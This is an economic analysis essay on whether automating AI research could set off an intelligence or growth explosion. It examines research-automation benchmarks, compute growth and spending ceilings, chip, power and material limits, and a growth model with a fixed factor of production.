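Benchmark problems differ from those in training a real model, so these results are only a rough guide to how much research AI could do. In Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, Favaro and Clark (2026) compared the company's models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

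Making a good decision is also different from having an important new idea, and the evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings relative to human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in AI's ability to carry out research and in its "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

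An experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI agents also run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly.

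However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Both findings could be right. At Anthropic, people still choose many of the research directions and can move agents to a new problem when the old one stops yielding gains, whereas the agents in the contest had to manage by themselves. If that explains the difference, human judgement is currently one of the weak links in AI research, and the feedback will become much stronger if AI systems acquire that judgement.

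Forecasters disagree about how soon that might happen. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8 percent chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. METR's recent measurements make the experts' forecast look less bold than it did at the time.

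### From capability to output

Even if AI capability exploded on today's chips, economic output might not. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, while output depends on broad ones. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for accelerating algorithmic progress doesn't include those broad capabilities.

Narrow capabilities could improve faster than broad ones because some work is much easier to check. An AI system that rewrites a training program can measure within hours whether the program runs faster. A system that manages a care home may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and there may be too few records of such decisions to train it. Algorithms could then become 1,000 times as efficient while the system got only slightly better at running the home. Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if the benefit they get from each percentage improvement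 in algorithms doesn't shrink too quickly.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly broaden its progress. This is plausible, but learning from fewer examples would not help where no relevant examples exist and somebody has to run a hospital or a factory differently to produce them.

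Whether better algorithms can replace more compute also depends on how much compute already exists. If the world's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since Restrepo's estimate for early 2023, it is now around 10^23 flops. At his 10^15 to 10^18 flops per person, that is equivalent to between 100,000 and 100 million people. A thousandfold improvement in software would raise this to between 100 million, about 1 percent of the world's population, and 100 billion, about 12 times the world's population. At the low end, total output would hardly change unless the AI workers were much better than people.

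Even an unlimited supply of AI workers might be confined to tasks that a computer can do. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link calculation, infinite productivity in all cognitive work raises output by just under a fifth. If the economy took ten years to get there, annual growth would be less than two percentage points higher during that decade, so an intelligence explosion could happen without a growth explosion.

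So far, the measured effect is even smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

AI could affect output much more by doing research outside AI. Suppose technology had been growing by 1 percent a year, and better software suddenly multiplied the world's total research effort by 1,000. With β for the whole economy at 3.1, technology would improve about sixfold in a decade, and output would grow by roughly 20 percent a year even without new chips. But new drugs would still need clinical trials, and new materials would still have to be made in a laboratory. If σ between thinking and physical experiments is 0.5 and the two start out equally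 important, unlimited thinking would only double the effective research effort, so technology would at first grow by 2 percent a year instead of 1.

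## How fast and how far compute can grow

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips was growing 3.3-fold a year. It added up the computing capacity of the chips that the major designers had sold since 2022. Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's provided most of the rest.

Growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

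The stock of compute eventually grows at about the same rate as the yearly additions to it. Suppose the stock has just grown 3.3-fold, from 100 to 330. If the yearly addition of 230 then grows 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows 2.7-fold in the next year, 2.6-fold in the year after, and then ever closer to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts growth in total capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

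The usual unit of AI compute is the H100-equivalent. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the total was about 4 × 10^22 operations per second. At the current pace of growth, it should be around 10^23 now.

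If compute grows 2.5-fold a year from there, it would take until late 2031 to match Restrepo's lower estimate for the work of all human brains, about a year longer than at the older growth rate. It would take until around 2039 to match the higher estimate, about three years longer than at the older rate.

### More spending and better chips

Compute grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year adjusted for inflation, or 45 percent unadjusted. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying 1.70 by 1.45 gives about 2.5, which matches the growth in additions to compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly three fifths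 of that growth and better chips for the rest.

The balance between growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar changes from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. In 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar rose by only 23 percent. In 2025, spending rose by 63 percent while performance per dollar rose by 91 percent, because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

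### The ceiling on spending

Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output and about 3 percent of US output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow, or find outside investors.

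Spending on compute can grow faster than output only while its share of output rises. The table shows how long that could last if spending starts at 1 percent of output and output grows by 3 percent a year. For compute to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year.

| Share of world output spent on AI | If spending grows 70 percent a year | If spending grows 2.3-fold a year |
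|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 percent | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 25 percent | 6.4 years | 4.1 years |

Total world investment, including houses, roads and power stations, is now roughly a quarter of output. So unless output starts growing much faster, the present pace can hardly last beyond the early 2030s, and investors may lose confidence well before then.

Once the share of output spent on compute stops rising, purchases of compute would grow by about 53 percent a year if output grew by 3 percent a year and chips improved by 49 percent. For purchases to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, output would have to grow by 68 percent a year.

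Growth in the stock of compute would slow gradually even if annual chip purchases stopped growing. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth in purchases, the stock would still grow by 60 percent in the first year of flat purchases, 38 percent in the second and 27 percent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

Leading AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew roughly threefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of all operational AI compute at the end of that year. If they started with 20 percent and those growth rates continued, they would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. An intelligence explosion that relied on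 the laboratories' growing stock of chips would therefore have to begin soon or rely on chip production expanding much faster.

### Whether chips will keep improving

Thompson and colleagues base their warning about slower growth in compute on ordinary microprocessors, which have improved more and more slowly:

- Performance rose by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, 23 percent until 2011, 12 percent until 2015 and only 4 percent until 2018.
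- Performance per dollar rose by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, 29 percent until 2008 and 8 percent until 2013.

This slowdown has so far not affected AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but does roughly 200 times as much computing, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. That is also a gain of 49 percent a year over the nine years between the two chips. Thompson and colleagues themselves report that more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold gain to language models between 2014 and 2023, or about 53 percent a year.

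An ordinary processor mainly has to finish a sequence of steps quickly, whereas an AI chip does many similar calculations at once, so designers can speed it up by adding more arithmetic units. But Thompson and colleagues argue that this has only postponed the problem. Both kinds of chip face the same fundamental limits, and their smallest features are approaching the size of atoms.

The recent figures also have weaknesses. They use manufacturers' specified peak performance, which real programs rarely reach. Performance per dollar has also grown unevenly, rising by only about 6 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2024. Epoch AI itself used a historical rate of about 30 percent a year when it estimated the growth of compute.

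Much depends on which rate continues, as the next table shows. It assumes that the share of output spent on AI has stopped rising and that output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly improvement in compute per dollar | Growth of compute purchases |
|---|---|
| 49 percent (AI chips since 2023) | 53 percent |
| 30 percent (the lower historical rate) | 34 percent |
| 8 percent (ordinary processors, 2008–2013) | 11 percent |

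Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with current technology. At 49 percent improvement a year, that would take 11 to 12 years. The historical slowdown is therefore a weak argument against rapid progress over the next few years, but it gives strong reason not to assume that such progress will continue for decades without a new way of making chips.

### Electricity, factories and materials

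AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the electricity use of New York state. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while their computing power rose about 17-fold. Their compute per watt therefore rose by about a third a year.

If that continues and the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, AI's power demand will nearly double each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would reach a tenth of the world's current electricity generation in about four years and exceed the total in under eight. Power would become a serious constraint at about the same time as money.

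Faster construction would speed up compute growth, but only after a delay. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects electricity generation to take about four years to double even if AI and robots could do all the work, and two more to double again. If data centres used a constant share of that electricity, and each watt still yielded a third more compute every year, compute could grow by about 60 percent a year at first and almost 90 percent a year later. That is slower than compute grows today but far faster than any economy has ever grown.

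Chip factories take years to build, and they are only one stage of production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, rather than the supply of processors themselves. Output can still jump when one stage catches up or a better design arrives. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. But each new design can provide such a jump only once, and sustained growth in the number of chips requires new factories.

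Data centres have been quicker to build. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Materials look like a weaker constraint, at least at first. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. If all mining became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9 percent. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, with somewhat slower growth. This argument works for inputs that have substitutes, but we can infer little from it about a mineral that chips can't do without, however small its share of costs is today.

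Governments could also restrict compute. Binder argues that regulation would only delay an automated economy, because the profits would be enormous and factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. This argument is more convincing for robots than for AI chips, since the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A small group of governments could slow the growth of compute for as long as they agreed. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so those two countries' policies matter most.

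### A fixed factor in the feedback loop

Suppose one input, such as land or a scarce mineral, has a fixed supply and always earns a share φ of income. Let output again pay for compute and let compute do the research. Output is now proportional to Z × Q^(1−φ), because doubling compute without doubling the fixed factor less than doubles output. Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of compute:

growth rate of compute = c × Z × Q^(−φ)

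growth rate of Z = b × θ × Q × Z^(−β)

As before, θ is the share of compute used for research. The only change is the term Q^(−φ), which makes compute less productive as it becomes more abundant relative to the fixed factor.

Let g be the growth rate of compute and z the growth rate of technology. The first equation implies that g rises at the percentage rate z − φ × g, and the second implies that z rises at the percentage rate g − β × z. The two growth rates approach a constant ratio, so both must then rise equally fast:

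z − φ × g = g − β × z

This gives z = g × (1 + φ)/(1 + β). Substituting it into the rate at which g rises gives:

dg/dt = g² × (1 − φ × β) / (1 + β)

Growth keeps accelerating only if φ × β is below 1. With β at 3.1, the fixed factor must earn less than about 32 percent of income. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition implies the same limit. The time until the singularity is (1 + β) / ((1 − φ × β) × g). The table shows the results when compute initially grows by 20 percent a year.

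| Fixed factor's share of income | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | Singularity after about 20 years |
| 10 percent | Singularity after about 30 years |
| 20 percent | Singularity after about 54 years |
| 30 percent | Singularity after about 290 years |
| 32.3 percent | Growth stays at 20 percent a year |
| 40 percent | Growth slows, to 16 percent after 20 years |

If the fixed factor's share is 10 percent, it delays the explosion by only a decade. At 30 percent, an explosion remains possible in theory, but the economy would grow at a nearly constant rate for generations. If research uses the fixed factor as intensively as production does, an explosion requires a lower share, below 1/(1 + β), or 24 percent.

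Davidson and colleagues likewise find that a fixed factor with a 10 percent share has only a mild effect. In the simplified version of their model, AI must take over just under 14 percent of tasks for growth to explode, up from just over 13 percent without the fixed factor. The effect is small because most of the feedback in their model comes from research on chips and software, which the fixed factor does not slow. A shortage that directly limited the number of chips would matter more.

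#### When the share does not stay fixed

All these results assume that the fixed factor's share of income never changes, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the fixed factor and everything else is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed factor's share rises as the economy grows. For example, if a mineral earns 1 percent of income and σ is 0.5, its share rises in proportion to output. When output has grown about 32-fold, the share passes 32 percent and acceleration stops. Output can never grow more than 100-fold. If σ is above 1, the share shrinks towards zero and the fixed factor eventually stops mattering.

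A factor's small share today is only modest evidence that it will stay unimportant. Its future importance depends on whether an economy with abundant AI researchers could find substitutes. Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer raw materials. That record is encouraging for metals and fuels, since engineers can redesign products to use less of them. Land and the energy that reaches the Earth are harder to replace.

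### Factories that build factories

Restrepo's model leaves open how fast an economy could produce more of its bundle of computing power, energy and machines. Binder tries to answer this while assuming no new technology except AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do physical work.

He argues that robots would not be especially expensive. If one cost $30,000, worked day and night and replaced labour worth $30 an hour, it would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

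His estimate of growth relies on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables show the buildings and equipment each one uses. He calculates which mix of industries can grow fastest while producing everything it needs, including its own robots and chips. In a simplified example, a set of factories worth $100 produces $140 of goods a year. If $40 goes to materials and $30 to replacing worn-out machines, the remaining $70 can buy more factories. The system then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70 percent a year, so it doubles in about a year.

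Binder gets a similar result from the actual tables, and says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of its output and extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them.

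Growth would be slower at first. In his simulations, total production initially takes several years to double because autonomous robots and the machine tools that could make more of them are scarce.

He calls this an industrial explosion, but growth at a fixed level of technology is exponential, so this counts as an explosion only by Erdil and Besiroglu's test of speed. He measures physical output rather than GDP because goods would become so cheap that adding them up at today's prices would no longer make sense.

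The estimate is a useful check on theoretical models because it is based on the inputs real industries use. But those inputs are averages for existing plants, and a new mine or port may need far more equipment than an old one. The tables also treat all semiconductor production as one industry, although a factory for leading AI chips depends on a few suppliers of very complex machines. Compute could therefore grow more slowly than steel or solar panels.

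Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But if that task were maintaining lithography machines, most of those workers would need years of training.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth will speed up as technology improves. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace the workers in fully automated factories. Eventually, very small machines might build almost any structure that physics allows, and the amount of physical labour could double in days or weeks.

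There is much less evidence for this last stage than for annual doubling. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 essay from Epoch AI, finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AI systems much better very quickly. But it argues that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for those systems to build particular technologies, such as nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a structure that would capture a star's energy). It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the machines they control, and then estimating how long the project would take.

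The only public example it found is another study by Binder, which designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that the system could double within weeks. Energy payback time limits growth in such a study. If a power system needs a year to generate the energy that went into building it, its growth rate cannot exceed 100 percent a year, even if nothing else limits it. A design on paper shows that physics allows faster growth, but not how long engineers would take to develop the system or how many parts of the supply chain would hold it back.

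### How much room there is

Forethought estimates how far each of its three feedback loops could go before reaching physical limits. These very rough estimates are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Feedback loop | What AI has to automate | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | About 6 |
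| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories | About 5 on Earth, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

The three loops could produce three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion would use only the first loop and have room for about 12 orders of magnitude of growth. An "AI-technology" explosion would add better chips, which raises the limit to about 18 orders of magnitude. A "full-stack" explosion would also include chip production, which raises it to about 23 on Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought estimates that the chance of progress accelerating is about 75 percent with the first two loops and 90 percent with all three.

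The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts would need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn, which accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude. The other seven come from a guess about how far algorithms could surpass the brain. The estimate for chips is firmer because it rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information.

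Even without software improvements, better chip technology and more chip production on Earth could increase the world's compute by about 11 orders of magnitude, from today's 10^23 operations per second to around 10^34. Capturing all the sun's energy would raise this to about 10^43.

Restrepo argues that there is "plenty of room for compute to grow", citing a much higher long-run figure of 10^54, compared with his estimate of 10^21 today. The figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is about 100 billion times what Forethought thinks the sun could support, so it assumes computers around a great many other stars. Steady exponential growth would not continue that far. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

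Exponential growth would use up the available room on Earth within decades. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase by 11 orders of magnitude in about 28 years. At 53 percent a year, the same increase would take about 59 years. Physical limits therefore apply to Restrepo's steady growth as much as to an explosion.

But growth in compute could still accelerate a great deal over 11 orders of magnitude. In the model with a fixed factor, the growth rate of compute is proportional to Q raised to the power (1 − φ × β)/(1 + β). If the growth rate starts at 20 percent a year and β is 3.1, then after compute has grown by 11 orders of magnitude, the rate would be about 9,600 percent a year without a fixed factor and about 1,400 percent if the fixed factor's share is 10 percent. If the share is 30 percent, the rate would be only 31 percent.

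Forecasts of growth rates in the thousands of percent are not credible. Factories take time to build, and Binder calculates that the industrial system can't double much faster than once a year with present methods. Growth would probably accelerate to that speed, then increase further only as new technology shortened the time machines need to copy themselves. This would still be a growth explosion while the rate was rising, and physical limits would end it only long after it had transformed the economy.

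The limits that could prevent an explosion apply much earlier. If AI can't automate physical production, spending on compute reaches its ceiling within several years, and compute then grows only as fast as output and chip improvements allow. If AI can automate it, the economy can generate more funding, electricity and factories, so these determine the speed of growth but don't prevent it from accelerating. A scarce input could then stop an explosion before it started only if it were both essential and hard to replace. Nobody has identified an input that clearly meets both conditions. But an automated chip industry doesn't exist yet, and its worst shortages may be in materials or machines that cost almost nothing today.
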